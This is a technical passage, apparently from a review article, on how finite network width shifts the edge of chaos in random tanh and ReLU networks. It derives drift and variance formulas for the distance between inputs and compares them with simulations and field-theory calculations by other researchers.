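After L layers, ln D has changed by the sum of L such steps. With infinitely many neurons, the bracket is exactly P(q*), so each step is ln χ₁ and ln D changes linearly with depth. At finite width, ln D follows a random walk.

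The steps vary partly because the bracket averages over only N neurons and partly because the conditions in the layer change with depth. The signal size Q_ℓ fluctuates around q*, and the difference between the inputs becomes partly aligned with the signal. The correlation r_ℓ = K_ℓ/√(Q_ℓ D_ℓ) measures this alignment and fluctuates around zero. These fluctuations are all typically of size N^(−1/2). Their first-order effects nearly cancel in the average step, but their squares change it by order 1/N.

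### The drift of the distance

The drift of the walk is its average step. Caesar derived it in three stages, beginning with the logarithm. Hold the signal size at q* and the alignment at zero. The N terms φ′(z_j)²η_j² are then independent, with mean P. Their mean square is 3P₄, where P₄ = E[φ′⁴] and the 3 is the mean fourth power of a standard Gaussian number. The average over the layer therefore has a relative variance of (3P₄/P² − 1)/N. Since E[ln(1 + ε)] ≈ −½ Var(ε), the average step loses

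(3P₄/P² − 1)/(2N).

This loss occurs for every activation function. P₄, the average of (φ′²)², is always at least P², the square of the average of φ′², so the loss is at least 1/N. It equals 1/N only if the slope has the same size everywhere, as in a linear network.

The next stage lets the signal size and the alignment take other values. Given Q and r, the average of the bracket is

P(Q) + 2r² Q P′(Q),

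where P′ is the derivative of P with respect to the signal size. For tanh P′ is negative, because a larger signal pushes more neurons into the flat parts of the curve. Alignment of either sign makes matters worse. When the difference is aligned with the signal, it is largest at the neurons with the largest pre-activations, and there the slope of tanh is smallest.

Averaging over networks then requires the sizes of the two fluctuations. Each layer multiplies the deviation x = Q − q* by a factor F′ = σ_w² V′(q*), the slope of the variance map at its fixed point, and adds fresh noise from the N neurons. The deviation settles into a steady spread, as does the alignment, whose factor per layer is F′/√χ₁:

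N E[x²] = σ_w⁴ (V₄ − V²) / (1 − F′²)

N E[r²] = σ_w² E[φ²φ′²] / [ q* P (1 − F′²/χ₁) ]

The curvature F″ of the variance map also moves the average signal size slightly away from q*, by N E[x] = F″ · N E[x²] / (2(1 − F′)). Collecting everything of order 1/N gives

drift = ln χ₁ + a₁/N,

a₁ = −½(3P₄/P² − 1) + 2q*(P′/P) N E[r²] + (P′/P) N E[x] + ½(P″/P − P′²/P²) N E[x²].

The factors of N make a₁ independent of the width. It depends only on the activation function and on the place along the critical line. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, the mean-field line passes through σ_w² = 1.76 with a steady signal of q* = 0.57. Evaluating the formula there gives:

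| Part of a₁ | Cause | Value |
|---|---|---|
| −½(3P₄/P² − 1) | Logarithm of an average over N neurons | −1.51 |
| 2q*(P′/P) N E[r²] | Alignment of the difference with the signal | −0.40 |
| (P′/P) N E[x] | Average signal slightly below q*, where tanh is steeper | +0.13 |
| ½(P″/P − P′²/P²) N E[x²] | Signal size spread around its average | +0.10 |
| a₁ | | −1.68 |

The logarithm accounts for nine-tenths of the total. The formula does not require the other parts to be negative, and two of them are positive here, but small. Caesar found a negative a₁ at every point tested along the tanh line.

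In a scale-free network, such as a linear or leaky ReLU network, P does not depend on the signal size. Only the logarithmic part remains, and a₁ is −1 for a linear network and −C_α/2 for a leaky ReLU network. These values equal the drifts of a single input's squared norm.

The variance of the walk grows by b₁/N per layer, with

b₁ = (3P₄/P² − 1) + (P′/P)² σ_w⁴ (V₄ − V²)/(1 − F′)² + 2(P′/P) σ_w² (E[φ²φ′²] − PV) / [P(1 − F′)].

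At the same tanh point, b₁ is 3.99. Fresh fluctuations in each layer contribute 3.03, and correlations between successive steps contribute the other 0.97. These correlations arise because, after a layer with an unusually small signal, the next few layers also tend to have small signals, and the distance tends to grow in all of them.

The derivation assumes that the signal size settles within far fewer than N layers. At this point F′ is 0.52, so a deviation roughly halves at every layer.

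### How much distance a typical network loses

On the mean-field line ln χ₁ is zero, and the typical squared distance after L layers is e^(a₁L/N) times its starting value. With a₁ = −1.68, a network of width 64 and depth 96 keeps e^(−2.52), or 8%. The walk also gives the spread between networks, if one treats ln D as Gaussian with variance b₁L/N:

| Width N | Depth L | Typical squared distance left | Middle half of networks | Networks in which it shrank |
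|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 96 | 0.08 | 0.015 to 0.42 | 85% |
| 1,024 | 96 | 0.85 | 0.57 to 1.29 | 60% |
| 64 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.45 to 1.31 | 63% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.86 to 1.12 | 53% |

A network 1,024 wide and 10 deep behaves almost as mean-field theory predicts. At width 64 and the same depth, the typical loss is 23%, but individual networks vary by more than that in both directions.

The drift can also be expressed as a correlation depth. Mean-field theory gives an infinite ξ_c on the critical line, but at width N a small squared distance there typically falls by a factor of e every N/1.68 layers, which is 38 layers at width 64 and about 610 at width 1,024. By this measure, a network of width 64 on the mean-field edge of chaos is in the ordered phase, with an effective χ₁ of 0.974.

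These figures describe one pair of inputs in many networks, whereas training sends many inputs through one network. Caesar therefore passed 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks, 64 wide and 200 deep, using explicit weight matrices at the same mean-field point. Averaged over all pairs, ln D fell by 5.29, compared with 5.24 from the formula. The distance shrank for 93% of pairs. About 40% of the variance in ln D was common to all pairs in a network, and the rest differed from pair to pair, so a few pairs can move apart even in a network where most move closer.

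Inputs that start far apart also lose distance to the curvature of the activation function, at the compression rate κ, which is about 0.16 at σ_b² = 0.05. The loss per layer is κε from curvature and 1.68/N from finite width, so the two are about equal at a decorrelation ε of 0.16 for width 64 and 0.01 for width 1,024. Pairs more similar than this lose more to finite width, though only roughly, since a₁ applies strictly to small distances. Tamai and colleagues had already seen an extra loss of this kind in simulations of tanh networks 50 to 400 neurons wide. They added a term −(μ/N)ε to the compression law, fitted μ ≈ 0.66 to the average over 10,000 networks, and left the calculation of μ open. Because μ describes an average over networks, it is not directly comparable with a₁.

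### The shift of the critical weight variance

Caesar defines the finite-width edge of chaos as the settings at which the drift is zero, so that the typical distance neither grows nor shrinks. This requires

ln χ₁ = −a₁/N.

Since a₁ is negative, χ₁ must exceed 1. To find the change in σ_w² at a fixed bias variance, divide by the rate at which ln χ₁ grows with σ_w²:

Δσ_w² = −a₁ / (N · ∂ln χ₁/∂σ_w²),  with ∂ln χ₁/∂σ_w² = 1/σ_w² + (P′/P) V/(1 − F′).

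Larger weights amplify the distance, which contributes 1/σ_w² to the growth rate of ln χ₁ with σ_w², or 0.57 at the tanh point used above. They also raise the steady signal q*, which pushes neurons into the flat parts of tanh and lowers their slopes. This contributes −0.35, so the net rate is 0.21. Dividing 1.68/N by this rate gives a shift of 7.9/N, or 0.12 at width 64 and 0.008 at width 1,024.

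The size of the shift therefore depends on what is held fixed. If the bias variance stays at 0.05, σ_w² needs to rise by 7.9/N, which gives σ_w² ≈ 1.88 at width 64. If the bias variance instead falls so that q* stays at 0.57, σ_w² needs to rise by only about 3/N, which gives σ_w² ≈ 1.81 and σ_b² ≈ 0.036 at the same width. To first order, both settings lie on the finite-width edge of chaos, because the correction shifts the whole critical line.

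### Without biases

The formula for the shift breaks down near the linear end of the mean-field line, at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0. Without biases, a tanh network whose weight variance is slightly above 1 has a steady signal of about (σ_w² − 1)/2. The average squared slope is then P ≈ 1 − 2q* ≈ 1 − (σ_w² − 1), which cancels the gain from the larger weights to first order. What remains is quadratic:

ln χ₁ ≈ (σ_w² − 1)²/3.

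Near this end a₁ is close to −1, so the drift is zero when (σ_w² − 1)²/3 ≈ 1/N. The critical variance therefore exceeds 1 by an amount of order N^(−1/2), about √(3/N) in very wide networks. The quadratic approximation to ln χ₁ is accurate only very close to σ_w² = 1. At σ_w² = 1.31 it gives 0.032, while the actual value is about 0.019. Caesar therefore solved ln χ₁ = −a₁/N without this approximation and obtained a critical variance of 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256.

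The table compares these values with the first-order shift at σ_b² = 0.05 and with the correction that preserves the typical norm of a single small signal:

| Width N | One small signal, no bias: excess over 1 | Two inputs, no bias: excess over 1 | Two inputs, σ_b² = 0.05: shift 7.9/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.066 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.032 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

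Widening the network without biases from 64 to 256 cuts the excess by a factor of 2.4. An N^(−1/2) law would give a factor of 2 and a 1/N law a factor of 4, so the square-root law is only beginning to hold at these widths.

At width 64, the two corrections for networks without biases differ by a factor of 20. Between σ_w² = 1.016 and 1.31, the signal in a tanh network without biases settles at a positive size, but the network typically loses the difference between two inputs. Mean-field theory puts this whole interval in the chaotic phase.

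A search that tracks only one signal would therefore stop too early. Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, simulated tanh networks without biases, 3,000 layers deep and 25 to 1,000 neurons wide. They recorded how long the signal stayed above its starting size and tuned σ_w² until the distribution of these durations, and of a matching measure of size, looked most like a power law, a sign of criticality. They had to raise σ_w² above 1 by about 0.03 at width 25, 0.005 at width 100 and 0.001 at width 1,000. These increases range from close to the single-signal correction of 1/N to two and a half times smaller, and are far below the two-input shift. They also found that the smallest σ_w² at which 300-layer networks trained successfully fell towards 1 as the width grew. Both corrections shrink with width, so this trend does not show which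 one applies.

### How well the formulas hold

Caesar tested the drift by running the exact chain along the mean-field line of tanh, where ln χ₁ is zero and N times the drift should equal a₁ at every width. Each run was 2,000 layers long, with 6,000 runs at width 16, 3,000 at width 64 and 800 at width 256.

| Steady signal q* | a₁ from the formula | Measured, N = 16 | Measured, N = 64 | Measured, N = 256 |
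|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.02 | −0.64 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| 0.05 | −1.06 | −0.93 | −1.08 | −1.07 |
| 0.15 | −1.21 | −1.24 | −1.22 | −1.21 |
| 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.54 | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| 1 | −2.05 | −2.10 | −2.06 | −2.07 |

The formula is accurate to within 2% at widths 64 and 256, and to within 3% at width 16 for larger signals. At width 16 with a small signal (q* = 0.02), the distance shrinks about a third more slowly than the formula gives. The signal size then needs about 26 layers to settle, which is more than the width, so the fluctuations of many layers overlap instead of dying out. The expansion in 1/N requires N(1 − F′) to be much larger than 1, and here it is 0.6. For tanh with a small signal, this condition means that q* must be well above 1/(2N).

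The measured variance b₁ was within 4% of the predicted value for q* of 0.05 or more at widths 64 and 256, but 7 to 11% too low at q* = 0.02. To check that the result is not specific to tanh, Caesar repeated the test at width 800 with the error function erf, another S-shaped curve. The drift matched the prediction to within 1% at all five signal sizes.

Caesar tested the shift by varying σ_w² at a fixed bias variance, for widths from 16 to 1,024, and recording where the measured drift changed sign. At widths of 256 and above, the result agreed with the formula within statistical error. At width 64 and σ_b² = 0.05, the simulation gave a shift of 0.14, while the formula gives 0.12. The relative difference falls as 1/N, as expected if the formula lacks a term of order 1/N². That term has no closed form for a nonlinear activation function, and in practice one finds the exact line by simulating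 the chain.

The chain and the formula start from the same equations, so their agreement confirms only the expansion. Simulations by other researchers provide separate evidence for the direction of the shift. Tamai and colleagues estimated the Lyapunov exponent of the distance in tanh networks with σ_b = 0.3, following each network for 100,000 layers. In narrow networks the exponent was negative at every σ_w in their range, so small differences always died out. The exponent rose with width, and in wide enough networks it changed sign at some σ_w. At width 50 their curve was already close to the infinite-width one. This is compatible with a real shift, because the exponent is half the drift and Caesar's formula puts the gap between the curves at only about 0.02 near the critical point. Over 100 layers, a gap of that size still reduces the distance by a factor of about 6.

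### ReLU networks and the angle between inputs

For ReLU the corrected weight variance is 2e^(5/(2N)), which also preserves the typical norm of one input. Preserving the typical distance between two inputs guarantees less here than in a tanh network. The difference between the inputs has a part along the signal, which is a difference in length, and a part across it, which corresponds to the angle between them. A ReLU network without biases is scale-free, so a difference in length stays in proportion to the signal at any depth, but the angle may not be preserved.

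Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated how the angle θ evolves in a ReLU network at criticality. For small angles and wide layers, the average of ln sin²θ changes in one layer by

−(2/(3π)) θ − 2/N,

and its variance grows by about 8/N. The term in θ is the mean-field effect of the kink in ReLU, and it fades as the angle closes, so that θ falls only as 1/ℓ at infinite width. The term 2/N stays the same size at any angle, so at finite width the typical angle eventually falls exponentially with depth. Over 96 layers at width 64 it multiplies sin²θ by e^(−3), or 0.05, in addition to the mean-field loss.

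Jakub and Nica compared their prediction with simulations of 5,000 random networks of width 256, starting from an angle of 0.1. After 30 layers, the simulated and predicted distributions of angles did not differ significantly, whereas mean-field theory predicts a single value. They also simulated 10,000 networks of width 1,024 to check the mean and variance of a single step at 100 angles.

Rescaling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases changes the lengths of the signals but not the angles between them, so no choice of weight variance can cancel the 2/N term. In a tanh network with biases, the signal size settles at q*, so a difference in length alone cannot preserve the distance between two inputs. The finite-width edge of chaos therefore also preserves the typical angle between nearby inputs.

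### Gradients follow the same walk

The corrected weight variance also keeps the typical gradient from vanishing or exploding. A small difference v between two inputs at the first hidden layer becomes Jv at the last layer, where J is the product of the weight matrices and slopes in between. Backpropagation multiplies by the transposes of the same factors in reverse order, so a gradient u at the last layer becomes Jᵀu at the first.

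Any such matrix J stretches N mutually perpendicular directions by N factors, its singular values σ₁, …, σ_N. The transpose Jᵀ has the same N factors, though along different directions. If v points in a random direction, its components along any set of perpendicular directions are independent Gaussian numbers ζ_i, up to a common scale, and the same holds for u. Both |Jv|²/|v|² and |Jᵀu|²/|u|² are therefore distributed as

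Σ_i σ_i² ζ_i² / Σ_i ζ_i².

The argument works for every width, depth, activation function and weight distribution. Unlike the derivation of Schoenholz and colleagues, it does not treat the backward weights as independent of the forward ones. The logarithm of the squared gradient thus has the same drift ln χ₁ + a₁/N and the same variance b₁/N per layer as the logarithm of the squared distance. The gradient with respect to a layer's weights shrinks or grows in the same way, because it combines this backward signal with the previous layer's activations, whose size stays nearly constant.

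Caesar checked this with explicit weight matrices in tanh networks at σ_b² = 0.05, 400 layers deep and 16 to 256 neurons wide. At width 64, over 4,000 networks, N times the drift was −1.681 for distances and −1.682 for gradients, compared with −1.678 from the formula. On the mean-field edge of chaos, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.076 of its output value, compared with 0.081 from e^(a₁L/N). In a quarter of the networks, the fraction was below 0.015. When σ_w² was raised to 1.884, the corrected value for this width, the median fraction was 0.83. It stayed below 1 because the shift formula treats ln χ₁ as linear in σ_w², which leaves a drift of about −0.13/N.

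The proof assumes a gradient that starts in a random direction, whereas the gradient of a real loss depends on the network's output. Caesar therefore repeated the measurement with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, on MNIST images in 2,000 networks of width 64. The median 96 layers below the output was 0.076 for the real gradient and 0.078 for a random one. With the corrected weight variance, the medians were 0.81 and 0.85. The drifts agreed within their errors both times, so the theorem's assumption makes almost no difference at the start of training.

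## Why did calculations find no shift when simulations did?

Two calculations of finite-width corrections found exactly the same critical point as mean-field theory, but simulations of narrow networks found the transition at larger weights. The calculations averaged over all random networks and kept only the first power of L/N. The simulations followed individual networks, often far deeper than they were wide. Caesar argues that both results can be right, because the average over networks and the typical network have different critical points. This explains most of the disagreement, but some of the published numbers don't fit the explanation.

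### How pre-activations stop being Gaussian

The calculations expand around mean-field theory in powers of 1/N, with the infinite-width result as the leading term. The first hidden layer needs no correction because the input is fixed, so each pre-activation is a sum of independent Gaussian terms and is itself Gaussian. From the second hidden layer on, a pre-activation is Gaussian only when the previous layer's activations are held fixed. Its variance Q_ℓ differs between networks, so its distribution across networks is a mixture of Gaussians, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

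The fourth cumulant measures this departure. For a variable z with mean zero it is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²]², which vanishes for a Gaussian. For a given Q_ℓ the mean fourth power of a pre-activation is 3Q_ℓ², so over all networks the fourth cumulant is

3(E[Q_ℓ²] − E[Q_ℓ]²) = 3 Var(Q_ℓ).

A single neuron's pre-activation is therefore non-Gaussian exactly to the extent that the signal size varies between networks. The shared variance also makes the neurons of a layer dependent, since a network with a large Q_ℓ tends to have large pre-activations throughout that layer.

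Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proved a recursion for Var(Q_ℓ). In the notation used here it reads

Var(Q_{ℓ+1}) = σ_w⁴(V₄ − V²)/N + F′² Var(Q_ℓ) + terms of order 1/N²,

starting from Var(Q_1) = 0. V and V₄ are the mean square and mean fourth power of the activation, and F′ = σ_w²V′ is the slope of the variance map, all taken at the signal size of layer ℓ. The first term is the fresh noise from averaging over N neurons. The second carries over the variation already present, multiplied by the square of the factor by which a layer multiplies small deviations in signal size. Yaida had derived the recursion earlier with the less rigorous methods of physics, and Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed the approach in their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022).

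The sixth and eighth cumulants obey similar recursions. To leading order in 1/N, each recursion depends only on cumulants of its own order or lower, so one can solve them in turn. These recursions form the hierarchy in the title of Hanin's paper.

### Growth with depth at criticality

For ReLU with He's rule, F′ is 1 and the fresh noise is 5q²/N per layer, where q is the constant mean signal size. The variance therefore just accumulates. After ℓ further layers,

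Var(Q)/q² ≈ 5ℓ/N,

and the fourth cumulant of a neuron, divided by its squared variance, is three times this. The exact value is also available, because Q is a product of independent factors with mean 1 and relative variance 5/N. It is (1 + 5/N)^ℓ − 1, which shows how far the leading term can be trusted:

| Width N | Layers ℓ | Leading term 5ℓ/N | Exact relative variance of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
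| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 32 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 64 | 96 | 7.5 | about 1,370 |

Each order of the expansion adds a factor of ℓ/N, where ℓ is the network's depth and N its width. The later terms are therefore negligible when the network is much wider than it is deep, but otherwise they outweigh the first term.

For tanh at the linear end of the critical line (σ_w² = 1, no biases), the signal fades as q = 1/(2ℓ). The slope F′ is then about 1 − 4q = 1 − 2/ℓ, and the fresh noise is 2q²/N = 1/(2ℓ²N). Treating depth as continuous turns the recursion into

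dVar(Q)/dℓ = −(4/ℓ) Var(Q) + 1/(2ℓ²N),

whose solution at large depth is Var(Q) = 1/(6ℓN). Divided by q² this gives

Var(Q)/q² ≈ 2ℓ/(3N).

In a linear network, the relative variance would be 2ℓ/N. The curvature of tanh pulls unusually large signals back towards the average, which reduces the variance by two-thirds, to 2ℓ/(3N). Hanin showed that the coefficient 2/3 is the same for a class of tanh-like functions. The same paper also covers the derivative of the output with respect to an input, which describes how a small difference between inputs travels through the network. Its corresponding relative variance is 8ℓ/(3N), four times as large.

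The variation in signal size grows with L/N only if F′ is 1 or approaches it. Hanin includes this condition in the definition of criticality, which restricts tanh to the linear end of its edge-of-chaos line. Further along the line, F′ is below 1 and the variation levels off. At σ_b² = 0.05, where F′ is 0.52, the recursion gives a relative variance of about 0.93/N at any depth beyond the first few layers. A single neuron then stays nearly Gaussian even in a very deep network, with a normalised fourth cumulant of about 0.04 at width 64. But the logarithm of the distance between two inputs still accumulates noise in every layer, so mean-field theory may fail for pairs of inputs even when each neuron is nearly Gaussian.

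These recursions assume the infinite-width critical settings and calculate corrections there. Determining whether the critical point itself moves also requires calculations at nearby settings.

### A loop expansion around the critical point

Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *The edge of chaos*, set out to do this with quantum field theory. They replaced the layers with a continuous depth and described the network by a differential equation with added noise. In this equation, each neuron's signal decays at a fixed rate and receives input from the other neurons through weights of variance σ_w²/N. With depth measured in units of the decay time, the linear version of the model is critical at σ_w² = 1. They calculated the average product of a neuron's signal at two depths as a function of the frequency ω at which the signal varies with depth.

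Their expansion writes this average as a sum of diagrams. Every pair of interactions in a diagram contributes a factor 1/N, and every closed loop around which all neurons can run contributes a factor N. In the simplest diagrams the two cancel, so these diagrams matter even at infinite width. Their sum is a geometric series in σ_w²/(ω² + 1), equal to

(ω² + 1)/(ω² + 1 − σ_w²).

In the next class of diagrams one loop has no free neuron, which leaves a factor 1/N, and one position along the depth is unconstrained, which contributes a factor L. Together they multiply the result by

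1 + (L/N) · σ_w² / [2(ω² + 1 − σ_w²)].

As in the infinite-width theory, both expressions first diverge at ω = 0 when σ_w² reaches 1. Grosvenor and Jefferson therefore found corrections to the correlation length (here the depth over which one input's signal stays correlated with itself) but no shift in the critical point. When they repeated the calculation for tanh, approximated by h − h³/3, the only new divergence was at larger weights than the original one, where their formulas were no longer valid.

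They warned that the conclusion "should however be regarded with skepticism", because the geometric series converges only for σ_w² below 1. The theory therefore covers only the ordered phase, and the part of it that it covers shrinks towards the critical point. Their corrected correlation length shows how quickly. With ξ₀ = 1/√(1 − σ_w²) for the uncorrected length, it is

ξ = (ξ₀/2) [1 + ξ₀² + (L/8N)(1 + 3ξ₀²) ξ₀² σ_w²].

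Near the critical point, the ratio of the finite-width term to the leading term is about (3L/8N) σ_w²/(1 − σ_w²), where L is depth and N is width. At width 1,000 and depth 100, the two terms are equal when σ_w² is about 0.036 below 1. A shift of order 1/N would be about 0.001, well within the region where the expansion fails. Fischer (2025), in *Mechanics of deep neural networks beyond the Gaussian limit*, used a field theory of trained networks and also found that fluctuations grow near criticality.

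The form of the correction is ambiguous as well. If a quantity diverges as 1/A, where A = 1 − σ_w², and finite width moves the divergence by a small amount s, then

1/(A − s) = (1/A)(1 + s/A + s²/A² + …).

If the point where a quantity diverges moves, the first-order term in that quantity's expansion still diverges at the old point, but more strongly than the original quantity. The L/N term that Grosvenor and Jefferson calculated behaves this way, and its positive sign would correspond to a shift towards smaller weights. The rest of the series cannot be inferred from one term, so the calculation neither demonstrates nor rules out a shift.

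### A symmetry argument for no shift

Terin (2025), in *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. The paper describes a network by continuous fields, one for the neurons' activity and one for their connections. The equations must keep their form when the phase of the activity field changes independently at every point. This requirement, called local gauge symmetry, restricts which corrections finite width can produce.

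The argument concerns the mode, or pattern of fluctuation, that first becomes unstable as the coupling strength g increases. Let Σ be the correction that interactions add for this mode at the uncorrected critical point, and let A_g be the rate at which the mode's uncorrected stability changes with g. To first order, the critical coupling then moves by Σ/A_g. Terin sets Σ to zero and obtains no shift, apart from terms of order Σ², because the correction may act only on other modes, or the symmetry may remove the part that would act on this one. The critical point therefore stays fixed to first order if Σ is zero, but Terin does not calculate Σ for an ordinary feedforward network to show that it is, and accepts that higher orders may shift the point.

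For a linear test case, Terin reuses Grosvenor and Jefferson's formula and describes its L/N term as regular at the mean-field critical point. But the term has the square of ω² + 1 − σ_w² in its denominator, so at the critical point it diverges at ω = 0.

Terin also simulated tanh and ReLU networks 200 neurons wide and 40 layers deep, without biases, and measured the average logarithmic growth of a small perturbation per layer. This growth rate changed sign close to the mean-field threshold. An average of logarithms describes the typical network, so the shift should be present in these data, but it is too small to notice. For ReLU at this width, the typical growth rate is zero at σ_w² = 2.025 instead of 2. At σ_w² = 2 it is −0.006 per layer, compared with −0.15 at σ_w² = 1.5. For tanh, the two-input correction puts the threshold near 1.15, but once the signal has settled, the rate stays within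 about 0.003 of zero from 1 to 1.15. The curve is too flat to tell the two thresholds apart at a depth of 40.

### When a shift looks like a correction

Caesar's reconciliation starts from the random walk of ln D, where D is the squared distance between two nearby inputs. On the mean-field edge of chaos its drift is a₁/N per layer and its variance grows by b₁/N per layer. If ln D is roughly Gaussian after L layers, then

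typical D ≈ D₀ e^(a₁L/N),  mean D ≈ D₀ e^((a₁ + b₁/2)L/N).

For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the typical distance shrinks because a₁ is −1.68, but the mean distance grows because a₁ + b₁/2 is about +0.32.

For a network much wider than it is deep, either exponential is approximately 1 + cL/N, where c is the coefficient in the exponent. A small change δ in the weight variance, of order 1/N, has the same effect, since it multiplies D by e^(0.21δL) ≈ 1 + 0.21δL at this point on the line. At fixed depth, a displaced critical point therefore can't be distinguished from a correction proportional to L/N. The two become distinguishable only when L is comparable to N, because criticality depends on whether the distance survives at great depth. The first-order approximation fails at that depth. At L = N it gives a typical squared distance of 1 − 1.68 = −0.68 times its starting value, which is impossible, while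 the exponential gives 0.19. The random walk avoids this problem because it adds the logarithms of successive factors, which includes the higher powers of L/N.

The two exponents also put the critical points on opposite sides of the mean-field line. To keep the typical distance constant, σ_w² has to rise by 7.9/N. To keep the mean distance constant, it has to fall by 0.32/(0.21N), or about 1.5/N. At width 64 this gives three values:

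| Quantity that stays constant with depth | Critical σ_w² at N = 64, σ_b² = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Mean squared distance over many networks | about 1.74 |
| Squared distance in mean-field theory | 1.76 |
| Typical squared distance | 1.88 |

The first value is rough, because it assumes that even the tail of the distribution of ln D is Gaussian. Caesar measured the growth rate of the mean directly along the tanh line, and N times that rate was between 0.1 and 0.8. The sign agrees with the estimate, but the size is uncertain.

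As with the norm of a single signal, a few rare networks account for much of the mean. At width 64 and depth 96, the Gaussian estimate gives a typical D of 0.08 times its starting value and a mean of 1.6 times. Half of that mean comes from the 0.7% of networks in which D has grown more than 30-fold. A small sample can easily miss these networks, so even a simulation that reports averages may give a value close to the typical D instead of the true mean.

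The mean shifts only if the activation function is curved. In linear and ReLU networks, b₁ is exactly −2a₁, so the two parts cancel and the mean-field critical point preserves the mean distance at every width.

### What this explains in the calculations

Both field theories rely on first-order calculations of an average, which by this argument cannot settle the question. The argument is a less complete account of Grosvenor and Jefferson's calculation, because they followed the signal of one input at two depths, whereas the edge of chaos concerns the distance between two inputs. They used a two-input calculation only to locate the infinite-width critical point.

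Their model also reuses one weight matrix in every layer, as a recurrent network does. In a linear feedforward network with new weights in every layer, each layer multiplies the mean squared signal by exactly σ_w² at any width, so the mean has no L/N correction. The L/N term in their linear model must therefore come from the reuse of weights, which Caesar's random walk does not include. The possible shift towards smaller weights in their model is in the same direction as the mean-distance result for tanh, but has a different cause.

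### What this explains in the simulations

The simulations by Tamai and colleagues and by Ghavasieh and colleagues fit the argument about typical networks. A Lyapunov exponent measured along one very deep network gives the typical growth rate, and so does how long a signal lasts in individual networks.

Tamai and colleagues found that the average decorrelation fell faster than mean-field theory predicts, which seems to conflict with the expectation that the mean of a small distance grows. Caesar reproduced the faster fall for inputs that start far apart. The difference comes from compression, which removes κε² per layer from a decorrelation ε. Because this loss is quadratic, it is largest in the rare networks where the inputs are still far apart, and those networks would otherwise keep the mean high.

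The largest width scan needs more care. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, simulated fully connected networks 1,000 layers deep with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 neurons per layer. For each width they located the coupling strength at which the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero. It fell steadily with width, and they fitted

w_c = 0.00812 + 31.4 N^(−0.545),

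which they interpreted as a finite-size effect.

Most of this fall has nothing to do with a shift. They drew the weights uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 and multiplied them by the coupling strength, without dividing by √N. A neuron that sums N such inputs receives a signal that grows as √N, so the critical coupling must fall as N^(−0.5) even in mean-field theory. Their activation function is 1.7159 tanh(0.6666x), whose slope at zero is 1.144, and their update rule has no biases. Rescaling the variables turns this into an ordinary tanh network without biases, with

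σ_w² = 1.144² · N · (0.05w)²/3,

where w is the coupling strength. Setting σ_w² = 1 gives a mean-field critical coupling of 30.3/√N, close to the fitted prefactor of 31.4.

| Width N | Fitted critical coupling | Mean-field value 30.3/√N | σ_w² at the fitted coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.44 | 6.06 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 3.03 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 1.21 | 1.51 | 0.64 |
| 1,600 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

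The fitted coupling falls by a factor of 9.5 from width 25 to 1,600, and ordinary scaling accounts for a factor of 8. The remaining factor of 1.19 is in the direction expected from a finite-width shift. Its size is also plausible, since Caesar's two-input correction for networks without biases would give a factor of roughly 1.3 over the same range.

However, the fitted critical values disagree with the correction for the typical network. The correction predicts a critical σ_w² that is above 1 at every width and falls towards 1 as the network widens, whereas the fitted values start below 1 and move further from it. At width 1,600, both the mean and the typical critical point should lie within about 5% of 1, but the fit implies 0.57. With the weights that Vock and Meisel describe, small signals at that coupling would shrink by a quarter in every layer, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent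 of −0.28 instead of zero. The discrepancy must come from the fit, the set-up or the definition of the plotted coupling. Until someone resolves it, the scan supports a transition that moves with width but doesn't reliably measure how far it moves.

Grosvenor and Jefferson cite another experimental result that remains unexplained. In networks of width 784, the transition at σ_b² = 0.05 appears near σ_w² = 1.55, compared with the theoretical value of 1.76. At this width the typical critical point should lie about 0.01 above the mean-field value and the mean critical point about 0.002 below it. The observed shift of −0.21 has the same sign as the shift of the mean critical point but is about a hundred times as large, so neither critical point explains it.

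## Does a narrow network still have a sharp transition?

A tanh network keeps a chaotic phase unless it has only a handful of neurons per layer, but the border between order and chaos is sharp only in the limit of infinite depth. At finite depth, some random networks preserve the difference between two inputs while others with the same settings lose it. This happens in a band of settings around the finite-width edge of chaos.

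### Where the chaotic phase disappears

At infinite width, large enough weights always make a tanh network chaotic. They push most neurons into the flat parts of tanh, where a neuron passes on almost no difference between two inputs, and the fraction of neurons that stay near zero falls as 1/σ_w. But the weights also multiply the squared distance between the inputs by σ_w², so χ₁ still grows in proportion to σ_w.

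A narrow layer may have no neuron near zero at all. The distance then shrinks by a large factor in that layer, and the average logarithm gives such layers a lot of weight. With one neuron per layer, this rules out chaos entirely. Let z be the pre-activation and w a standard Gaussian number. Without biases, a layer multiplies a small difference by σ_w|w|φ′(z) and the signal itself by σ_w|w| tanh(z)/z. Once the signal has settled, the logarithm of its own factor averages to zero. Subtracting that average from the logarithm of the first factor gives the Lyapunov exponent of the difference:

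λ = E[ln(φ′(z) z / tanh z)] = E[ln(2z / sinh 2z)].

This is negative for every σ_w, because sinh 2z is larger in magnitude than 2z for any nonzero z. With biases, the same expression is an upper bound on λ, so adding them cannot produce chaos either.

This agrees with the negative exponents that Tamai and colleagues found in their narrowest networks at every σ_w they tried. Their curve at width 50 already nearly matched the infinite-width one, but the chaotic phase probably appears at much smaller widths, since Caesar found that the exponent changes sign at width 16 for bias variances of 0.05 and 0.20.

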